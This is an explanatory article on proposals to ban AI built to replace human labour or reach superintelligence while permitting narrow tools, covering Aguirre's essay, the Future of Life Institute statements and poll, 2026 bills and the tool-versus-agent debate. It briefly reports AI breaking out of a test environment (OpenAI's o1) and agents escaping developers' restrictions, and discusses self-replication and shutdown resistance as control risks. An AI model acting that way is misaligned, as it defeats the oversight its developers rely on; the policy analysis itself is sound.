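# Proposals to restrict AI built to replace human labour while permitting narrower tools

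## What the proposals ask for and where they came from

Since 2023 a loose alliance of campaigners, researchers and legislators has asked governments to stop anyone from building AI meant to replace people at most of the work they do, and to encourage AI for particular problems, such as finding a new drug or predicting the shape of a protein. Its members now include trade unions, evangelical leaders, Nobel laureates and some of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, and they do not all want the same thing. Much of their public language is about AI replacing people, but the bills they have drafted are mostly about keeping AI under control. A ban written for that purpose would cover different systems from one written to protect jobs.

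### The basic terms

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program is narrow, and so is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for. ChatGPT, for example, can draft a complaint to a landlord or explain a blood test. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that supplies much of the movement's vocabulary, Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes the two by how predictable they are. A chess program may find a move that no grandmaster expected, but it will only ever play chess. The range of things a general-purpose system can do may surprise even the people who trained it. Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow, as some people do, on the grounds that developers train them only to predict text. Predicting text well takes so many different abilities,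 he argues, that the training produces a general system.

An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. For example, a chatbot might list the flights to Lisbon, while an agent compares the fares, buys the ticket and enters the trip in a calendar. A labour-replacing system does a job in place of a worker, and it may be narrow or general. Software that answers a hotel's phone and takes the bookings replaces the receptionist, whereas software that finds vacant rooms during a call helps the receptionist do the job. Economists call it automation when a machine takes over a task that a person did, and augmentation when it makes the person more productive or gives them new tasks.

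Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary widely. Aguirre uses a strict one, in which "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and learns new skills as it goes, so that it could do any job that people do mainly by computer or phone. He also cites leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive work. No grandmaster can beat the best chess programs, and a superintelligent system would have a similar lead in nearly everything.

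Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Aguirre put the training of the large models of early 2025 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone alive did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many. Training produces an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and can cut a user off. Others publish them, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

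### Jobs, control and power

People who want to stop labour-replacing AI give three reasons, often together: it could take people's jobs, people could lose control of it, and it could give enormous power to the few companies and governments that own it. Aguirre treats these as separate dangers and points out that many of the risks would remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem of getting advanced AI to reliably do what people want.

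An AGI that always obeyed would remove the worry about control, but its owner could still dismiss the whole staff, and the more obedient the system was, the more power the owner would hold. Nobody would need to fear that a narrow system for transcribing court hearings would escape, but if it worked perfectly it might put an end to the profession of court reporter.

A legislator concerned about jobs would therefore have to restrict systems by their purpose or their effect on employment. Such a rule would cover some modest narrow systems and could exempt a very capable research model that no employer uses. A legislator concerned about losing control of AI would look at a system's abilities, such as whether it can copy itself or resist shutdown, regardless of its effect on jobs. Concentration of power depends on who owns the systems, so a ban on superintelligence does little about a monopoly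 in ordinary general-purpose AI. Competition law or public ownership would be more natural remedies for that.

The control argument can be made without appealing to unemployment. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, bases the case for a ban on the risks of extinction and the loss of national sovereignty. He considers superintelligence worse than nuclear weapons because a bomb cannot improve itself, replicate or resist being switched off.

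### From a pause to a prohibition

The campaign's first widely known document was an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded and that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published it on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. All three motives already appear in the letter, which asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones" and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, and objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders.

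The letter also said that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and it did not distinguish tools from systems built to replace people. It collected 31,810 signatures, but the labs did not pause. Aguirre reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on a test of PhD-level science questions, compared with 56% for a version of GPT-4 and about 70% for human experts.

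Aguirre first published his essay in November 2023 and released a rewritten version in March 2025. It differs from the letter in two ways that have lasted. Instead of a fixed period, he proposes keeping the "gates" to AGI closed until people have the science and institutions to open them safely. He also describes at length what to build instead, which he calls Tool AI: AI that does not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He makes the economic motive for AGI explicit as well, arguing that the companies want to capture a large share of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output by automating away the cost of human labour.

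The institute condensed the demand into one sentence in its Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015 signatures. The institute's announcement, Chase Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026; the institute's website now gives the October text this date), defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* on the campaign's own site sets a higher bar, "essentially all" cognitive tasks, and a statute would have to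 settle which definition applies.

The signatories disagreed somewhat about what they had signed. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the institute's announcement that it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording supports both readings, because the prohibition could be lifted if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable and the public supported it. Jobs have only a small place in the text. The campaign's site lists "human economic obsolescence" first among the concerns, but scientists could declare a superintelligent system safe and controllable even if it made most workers redundant. Only the requirement of public support could then keep the prohibition in place.

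### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else would be there, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which first appeared in The Verge. On 4 March, the Future of Life Institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles under five headings.

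The preamble describes two paths. On the first, a "race to replace", AI replaces people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles, while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions and their machines. On the second, "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" add to what people can do. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, quotes Aguirre justifying the document at its launch by warning that AI companies were about to eliminate jobs and concentrate power in a handful of billionaires.

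The principles are much stricter about control than about work. The section "Keeping Humans in Charge" repeats the Statement's prohibition on superintelligence, with the same two conditions. It would also forbid designs that let a system replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Powerful systems would need an off-switch. Highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable would need independent review before development starts, by a body with the authority to prohibit them.

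The few clauses about work are mostly under "Avoiding Concentration of Power", beside a clause against AI monopolies. They call for the prosperity that AI creates to be shared broadly, and for decisions about AI's role in transforming work to have democratic support rather than be imposed by a company or government. The word "jobs" appears only in the preamble, and no clause forbids employers from replacing workers, or developers from building systems for that purpose. A company that automated every call centre in the country with a narrow, obedient and clearly labelled voice system could probably comply with everything except the demand for democratic support.

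The remaining headings cover matters less related to either question, including protection of children from manipulative chatbots, labels on AI-generated content, a bar on legal personhood for AI, privacy, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. One clause there even presupposes some replacement, since it requires an AI system that performs functions in medicine, finance, law or therapy to fulfil the duties that bind the profession.

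By December 2026, the Declaration listed 908 named people and 313 organisations as endorsers. The people include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals also signed, as did Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of the best-known economists working on automation. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The figure of 313 deserves less weight than the names, because the list enters some organisations twice and counts a photographer's business and a private school the same as a national union. Some endorsers signed with reservations. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the liability and competition provisions would need more work before anyone could make policy from them.

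The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States, had reservations. On the day of the launch, its Tech Institute issued a separate statement that supports "the spirit" of the principles and affirms the five headings. The statement adds a point the institute evidently found missing, that work should be at the centre of every debate about AI policy because people's dignity depends in part on their work. The institute rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and wants workers to help decide when and how companies develop and deploy the technology, so that it does not displace them. Its eight policies include stronger collective bargaining, guardrails on AI in the workplace, worker training, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research and development. None of the eight would ban a type of system, and the statement does not mention superintelligence. The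 union body with the strongest interest in stopping replacement thus asked for bargaining power over how employers use AI, whereas the Declaration calls for a prohibition on building one form of it.

### The poll

The institute commissioned a survey to go with the Declaration. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) gives the results from 1,004 likely US voters, who answered through web panels on 19 and 20 February 2026. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements and rated their agreement with individual principles. The pollsters weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and performance on attention checks, which included questions about politicians who do not exist.

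| Question | Pro-control answer | Opposing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approach: people in charge, with strong limits, or fast and lightly regulated | 80% | 10% |
| AI under human control, or more independence for speed and scale | 77% | 11% |
| Prevent monopolies and share benefits, or accept concentration | 69% | 16% |
| Companies responsible for harms, or accountability only for negligence and fraud | 72% | 15% |
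| Prohibit superintelligence until science and the public agree (a principle to rate) | 69% agree | 9% disagree |

On the overall question, 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters took the pro-control side. Gaps this large are far beyond the stated sampling error of ±4.7 points. That margin is wider than the roughly ±3 points that a simple random sample of 1,004 would give, presumably because of the weighting, and is about what a sample of 435 would give. The survey is decent evidence that few American voters of either party will choose light regulation when the alternative is human control.

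The poll is much weaker evidence about labour-replacing AI. The favoured statement on the overall approach combined AI that serves people without replacing them, limits on concentrated power, protection of children, privacy and corporate liability. A respondent who cared only about children would have chosen it. The opposing statement, as the institute describes it, was about speed, light rules and markets, and did not mention replacing anyone, yet the institute reported the result as a rejection of the "race to replace". No question in the institute's report was about jobs alone. Respondents also did not have to weigh a prohibition against drawbacks such as a later cure or a Chinese lead, and support for regulation in the abstract often shrinks when drawbacks are attached.

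The poll that accompanied the 2025 Statement also needs to be read with caution. In the poll, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, announced that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which counts people with no opinion as opponents.

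### From principles to bills

Legislators took up the cause in 2026, and the change of motive is clearest in the work of Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. In March, he proposed a halt to building AI data centres in his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. According to Gizmodo, the halt would last until Congress had passed laws that, among other things, prevented job displacement and shared the economic gains from AI. Because the halt would apply to construction, a developer of narrow medical AI who needed a new data centre would have no obvious exemption.

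By September Sanders had shifted his focus to controlling AI. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI temporarily. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, they cited AI agents that had escaped their developers' restrictions and the danger of bioweapons, but did not mention employment. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with a similar aim on 8 September, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses backed the bill and the government opposed it.

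Casar said that the American bill would not pause all AI, and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. Support for the Declaration did not always extend to the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, had endorsed the Declaration, which has a clause against superintelligence. When the bill appeared, he told Roll Call (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026) that its sponsors deserved credit, but that his organisation favoured "a more measured approach".

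## How to tell a labour-replacing system from a tool

A law that restricts some AI systems and permits others needs a test that developers can apply before they build a system and that a court can apply afterwards. Existing rules offer little help. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 52 definitions of general-purpose AI and its subtypes across 17 jurisdictions. Most describe what a model produces, such as text or images, and few capture generality. Singapore's framework, for example, applies to AI that generates content, so it covers a small image generator but omits a highly general model that doesn't generate content. In the sample, 58% of instruments regulate general-purpose AI without defining it.

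### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre proposes the most detailed test. He takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does cognitive tasks). Many systems are strong in one or two of these, but he argues that so far only people combine all three. In his view, this combination makes people so effective and would let digital systems that had it replace them wholesale.

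An appendix to Aguirre's essay defines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must do this across a broad range of tasks. By these criteria, Aguirre classes driverless vehicles as autonomous but not general, AlphaFold as intelligent but not general, and GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor intelligent.

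Developers would face stricter requirements for systems that combined more of the properties. A developer could freely train a system with one strong property, but might have to satisfy a regulator that it was safe before releasing it. A system with two would need registration and independent audits. A national authority would have to approve the safety plan for a system with all three before training began. A cap on computing power would apply however many of the properties a system had. Aguirre would also make developers of three-property systems strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if nobody could prove fault. They could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was "weak", "narrow" or "passive", meaning that it lacked at least one of the properties.

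Aguirre counts an AI system as a tool if people can control it and it does not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The examples that trouble him least are strong in only one of these. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is highly intelligent at Go. A tool can still be dangerous, but Aguirre likens it to a chainsaw and a system that combines all three properties to a pet tiger. By control he means that people make the important decisions. Where a system acts alone, he wants its developer to be able to state the probability of a failure and justify the figure. He would also let people build general and capable systems from weaker parts, as long as no part comes close to AGI and people can follow how the parts work together.

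Counting properties is a crude way to measure danger, as Aguirre partly concedes. A narrow, passive model with a virologist's expertise might have only one strong property, but he thinks it should probably go in a higher tier. He also warns that greatly strengthening one property tends to strengthen the others. For example, it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be turned into an agent. This is awkward for his scheme, because passive, general and highly intelligent "oracles" are among the tools he expects the most from.

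The test also does more to keep AI under control than to protect jobs. In *Engineering the future*, the web version of his Keep The Future Human chapter on tools, Aguirre expects that stopping AGI would save many jobs from wholesale replacement by AI agents. But he still thinks huge displacement of labour is probable over a period of years, and he suggests some form of universal basic income or assets in response.

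### Purpose, breadth and use

One way to identify AI built to replace workers could be to ask developers why they are building it. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says it will try to build such systems itself. OpenAI would therefore be an obvious first defendant under a statute against developing AI for the purpose of doing most people's jobs.

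But a company can describe the same ambition in other words. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote *Our principles*, which restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but left out the definition. It referred instead to "empowerment" and to putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. Elsewhere OpenAI maintains that the human role becomes more important as AI improves, while predicting that AI systems doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. A purpose test would give every developer a reason to choose its words carefully, though nothing suggests that OpenAI chose its newer vocabulary to escape a law.

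Courts regularly infer intent from conduct. To establish a developer's purpose, they could look beyond its public statements to its internal plans, the tasks it trained the system on and the promises in its sales material. This approach might work against a firm that advertises an automatic receptionist with a calculation of the wages saved. It would work badly against the developer of a general model, which could truthfully say that it had no particular job in mind.

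Breadth looks easier to measure. In *A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI*, published on Inverted Passion, the Indian entrepreneur Paras Chopra proposes that governments score new AI systems on a scale of generality. They would encourage narrow systems such as AlphaFold and bar the release of any that scored above a threshold. He points out that psychologists already have validated measures of human cognitive abilities, and that a recent paper applies them to AI. Governments could adopt these measures and revise them every quarter. The rule, which he likens to pollution standards for car engines, would restrict deployment but not research. Chopra would leave problems that need general intelligence to people.

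Chopra worries mainly about jobs and the concentration of wealth, but his test fits the worry about jobs poorly. A general assistant that helped a solicitor draft letters could fail it, while a narrow system that replaced every lorry driver in the country would pass. The freedom to do research also leaves a gap. If a developer may use an unreleased system for its own work, it could sell the resulting software or legal advice without ever releasing the system.

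*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) raises a broader objection to regulating AI by its generality. The uses of a general system have no common purpose, so what they share tends to be technical, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. These features are poor guides to any particular harm, and rules written for such systems end up covering many uses but addressing each only superficially. This is a serious problem for a law about jobs, which would have to treat a model the same way whether it wrote birthday poems or processed insurance claims. It is less serious for a law about loss of control, because generality is itself part of that concern.

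A legislator could also wait to classify a system until a buyer has put it to use. Suppose that a developer sells two hospitals the same program for reading chest X-rays. One hospital runs it after a radiologist has read each scan, to catch anything the radiologist missed. The other lets it clear the normal scans by itself and cuts two radiologists' posts. Only the second hospital has used the program to replace labour. A rule about use would correctly apply to that employer, but a developer could not learn from it in advance what it may build. A tool can also come to replace workers without anyone deciding that it should. If the program let each radiologist read twice as many scans, and no more patients came, the hospital would eventually need half as many radiologists.

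### Six systems compared

The ratings for generality and autonomy below apply Aguirre's criteria. The last column is a rough judgement about likely use rather than a measurement.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Likely effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Helps biologists, and spares them some laboratory work |
| Translation system | Low | Low | Replaces translators of routine text; helps those who revise its drafts |
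| Driverless lorry | Low | High | Replaces the driver |
| X-ray reader | Low | Low, unless it clears scans alone | Helps or replaces radiologists, as the hospital chooses |
| Chat assistant | High | Low, until someone connects it to other software | Mostly helps its user; can replace staff who answer enquiries |
| Coding agent | High in the underlying model, lower in the product | High | Lets a programmer do more; may do a junior programmer's work |

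A driverless lorry only drives, but it does all of the driving itself. Aguirre would leave self-driving vehicles under their existing regulation, without the extra liability. That is reasonable if the worry is control, but a lorry driver whose job is at risk would see it differently. If the lorry drives as well as a professional, it has strong intelligence by the appendix's definition, as well as autonomy. A chat assistant that matches experts across many subjects also has two of the properties, generality and intelligence. The scheme therefore puts both systems in the same tier, although one does a worker's whole job and the other mostly answers questions.

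AlphaFold and a good translation system also share a tier, since each is expert, narrow and passive. They affect employment differently because few people were employed to predict protein structures, whereas translation is an occupation. A narrow system replaces workers when its one task is most of what somebody is paid to do, and a developer cannot find that out by testing the system.

The coding agent is the hardest to classify. The product writes software, but the model inside it can usually discuss contract law as well. The agent has two strong properties if the regulator examines the product, and three if the regulator examines the model.

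### Ways round a definition

A developer could exploit that uncertainty by selling one general model as a claims handler, a bookkeeper and a paralegal, each with its own name and a filter that refuses other work. Each product would look narrow, but an employer who bought all of them would have much of what the law forbade. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* recommends tighter definitions of the "model" layer (the trained network) and the "system" layer (the product around it). A law could close this gap by testing the model. Aguirre's definition of "narrow" comes close to this, because it requires developers to design and train a system for a fixed range of tasks, and a filter added later would not meet that requirement.

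If regulators test the model rather than the product, a harmless product built on a general model, such as an app that reads menus aloud to blind people, would count as general too. Regulators would also have to look inside the composite systems that Aguirre wants to permit, because from the outside an assembly of weak parts may look much like a set of products that all use one very strong model.

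Developers can also add autonomy after the regulator has finished testing. A language model by itself only produces text. Scaffolding is software that runs the commands in that text, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step, so the model can work through a long task. In 2025 Aguirre noted that scaffolding can turn language models into agents, and estimated a 90% likelihood that combining models with known techniques would bring their agency up to human level. He would therefore call a system passive only if it remained very limited in its ability to act alone "even under modest modification". This standard is sensible but difficult to apply. His own list treats GPT-4 as non-autonomous, but within weeks of its release hobbyists had connected it to other software through a program called AutoGPT, with poor results. A statute would have to set a numerical limit for "modest",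 perhaps in money or in hours of an engineer's time.

Retraining creates a similar difficulty for narrow systems. A chess program needs retraining before it can do anything else, and if that takes nearly as much work as starting again, exempting the program makes it no easier to build a labour-replacing system. But a translation system built from a large language model contains broad knowledge that a modest amount of further training might redirect to other work. Aguirre applies his clause about modification only to passive systems. He calls the scope of a narrow system "fixed" without specifying how hard it must be to change.

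Katalina Hernández, a lawyer, expects companies to comply with the letter of a vague ban and keep building the AI it was meant to stop. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), she compares this to multinationals that avoid tax by keeping audited books and breaking no law, yet still achieve perhaps 80% of what the law was supposed to prevent. Fines would not deter a company that could treat them as a cost of doing business. She cites the European Union's AI Act as a precedent, since it bans companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but not from building them internally.

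Hernández is most critical of definitions by outcome, such as "AI that could lead to human extinction", since nobody would be left to enforce them. She would rather ban precursors and set measurable limits, as nuclear agreements do with 8 kilograms of plutonium. Her tentative examples of precursors are the abilities to replicate autonomously and to deceive systematically. Her argument against outcome definitions is much stronger for extinction than for job losses, because a government that waited for the first wave of redundancies would be late but could still act. Measurable limits can also be gamed, and she expects this to happen if legislators fall back on computing power as the measure.

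The simplest way to evade a restriction on replacing workers would be to keep a person in the process in name only. Suppose a bank's program decides 2,000 loan applications a day and one employee has to click "approve" on each. In a seven-hour day, the employee has less than 13 seconds per application. The bank could still describe the program as a tool that assists a loan officer, and the program would count as one under a rule based only on whether a human made the final decision.

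### Whether tools stay tools

Some people doubt that tools can remain tools at all, a debate that predates today's language models. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a charity worried about uncontrollable AI, was trying to work out how to give an extremely powerful agent the right goals. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had neglected a safer alternative, modelled on Google Maps. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. It has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver.

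In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, whereas the agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually leave out the execution step, and Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run this way. He expected the same of AGI. A system could therefore count as a tool however general or intelligent it was, as long as it only gave advice.

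Critics had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and suggest what else to collect. They had also argued that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply the institute's theories of safe goals, and that the proper remedy was security to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair answer to the institute, but it concedes an important point for legislators, which is that systems will remain tools only if somebody enforces the rule.

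Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. He relied on Amdahl's law from computer engineering, which implies that if a person's approval takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half of the delay in each decision can at most double its speed, while a rival that removes its staff has no such limit. As the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay.

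People can also make the results worse. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, the humans' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Branwen's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also imitate a tool by doing nothing except report, so with enough experience it should never do worse than one. This argument concerns only performance, so a legislator may accept it and still prefer the weaker system. Branwen recognises this when he writes that regulation might slow the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

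In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler defended a view closer to Karnofsky's. He suggested that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task, and that one of these services could develop new ones. Agents would be one class of product among others, and nobody would need a single agent that kept rewriting itself. He used translation to illustrate how a system could have broad knowledge without broad goals. A superintelligent translator might draw on psychology, chemistry and history, but only to turn one text into another, and its task would end when the translation was finished.

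Drexler's proposal is about controlling AI, and it would protect almost nobody's job. He expects AI to bring "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks". Developers have also organised their work differently from how he suggests. They train one general model at great expense and adapt it cheaply to many uses, because training a large model from scratch for every task would be wasteful. Companies buy AI as separate services, but many of these are versions of the same few models, so a flaw in one model can appear in every service built on it.

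As of 2026, Branwen's forecast about demand looks right. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex read a program's files, edit them, run the tests and try again, often with nobody watching each step. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that AI companies make their models more agentic because users want it. The site also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. This is good evidence that the model took initiative on a task people had set, but much weaker evidence that it had aims of its own.

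Branwen was less accurate about where the intelligence would come from. Language models learned much of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing their data or acting on anything, and developers turned them into agents afterwards. Karnofsky's separation between advising and acting has therefore partly survived. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run inside an agent program, and many coding agents let users either approve each command or leave the program to run unattended.

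Karnofsky, however, imagined programmers making that choice when they wrote the software. In current products the customer makes it and can change it repeatedly. A law to keep such a product a tool would have to cover the setting as well as the model, for instance by requiring developers to remove the unattended mode. Customers who had found the work went faster without their involvement would have reason to want that mode back.

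## Whether narrow systems can deliver the promised benefits

A ban on AGI is much easier to defend if people would give up little by accepting it. Aguirre thinks they would give up little because tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". A government that agreed with him could offer voters both a ban and new medicines. Otherwise, it would have to explain to patients why they should wait for treatments.

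### Aguirre's argument

In the Keep The Future Human chapter on tools, Aguirre notes how little use people have made of the AI they already have. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of rapid economic growth even if nobody trained a larger one. Aguirre adds that some of the most capable systems are narrow and can take little computing power to train. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, so a limit on computing power meant to stop AGI would hardly affect it.

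He then argues that science already has enough experts, and that researchers in fields such as nuclear physics and medicine need better tools. Finally, he argues that even if AGI would bring some great benefit that tools never could, people could still get it later, once they knew how to build AGI safely, whereas they could not undo a catastrophe.

These steps don't all support the same law. Webb was talking about general models, and Aguirre's tools include general systems that only answer questions. A rule that allowed only narrow AI, such as Chopra's threshold for generality, would exclude some of the tools Aguirre is counting on. But his point about waiting would hold even if tools disappointed, because it depends on the size of the risk.

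### What specialised systems have done

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the usual example of a useful narrow system, and a good one. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to find in a laboratory. At an international contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable with laboratory results. Google DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins by 2022. In June 2025 the company announced AlphaGenome, which reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how a mutation will change the activity of nearby genes. It matched or beat the best rival models in 24 of 26 tests of such predictions.

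Weather forecasters now rely on narrow AI every day. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its conventional one, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The centre reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones more accurately.

In medical imaging, the best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Software scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. In results published in 2025, this method found 29% more cancers than the usual two readings, with 44% less reading for the radiologists. In January 2026 the researchers reported in *The Lancet* that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women had come to light between screenings with the software, and 1.76 without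 it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the new method was no worse. As with the hospital X-ray program, the reading time saved could also mean fewer posts for radiologists.

All these systems had a well-defined question and a large archive to learn from. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent half a century collecting, and the forecasting model learned from decades of weather records. A predicted structure is also only an early step towards a drug, which still needs years of trials. These examples therefore support Aguirre where someone has already gathered the data and can score the answers, but they are weaker evidence about problems that require a new idea.

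### What general systems did in 2026

Some of the year's most impressive research came from general models. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one example, from work with a company called Theorem. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never crashing, and it used to take experts years. Programmers more often use fuzz tests, which try only a sample of odd inputs to see whether any of them breaks the program. Anthropic's model Claude produced proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, covering every input up to a certain size.

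Aguirre listed a national effort to make software verifiably secure among the things that governments should do instead of building AGI, and a general model, Claude, has now started on this work. It proved that 239 test programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed check on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code, according to Alperen Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). The proofs apply to a model of one type of computer, and the libraries that the programs test may still have other bugs.

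A specialised system might have been able to do this job. Keles notes that Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, also verifies programs and hardware designs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove, which requires understanding what the software is for. In Anthropic's project, the existing fuzz tests largely determined what to prove, leaving the kind of work a prover is built to do. But Claude also patched bugs it found, which a system that only wrote proofs would have had to leave to a programmer.

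The invariant subspace problem is a harder case for Aguirre. A linear operator moves the points of a space, for example by rotating or stretching it. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. Every operator has one if the space uses complex numbers and has a finite number of dimensions (two or more). Mathematicians wanted to know whether this also holds for every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that physicists use in quantum mechanics.

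The invariant subspace problem is whether every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones, the origin alone and the whole space. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) traces the partial results back to 1954. In 2013 two specialists announced that the answer was yes, but a gap in their proof came to light within days. The answer is no, because Claude has constructed an operator with no such subspace, in a five-page paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December 2026. Claude built the operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, each based on a larger finite-dimensional block than the last. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ran the formal version through three proof checkers and confirmed that it concerns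 Hilbert spaces rather than the broader class of spaces for which mathematicians found counterexamples in the 1980s.

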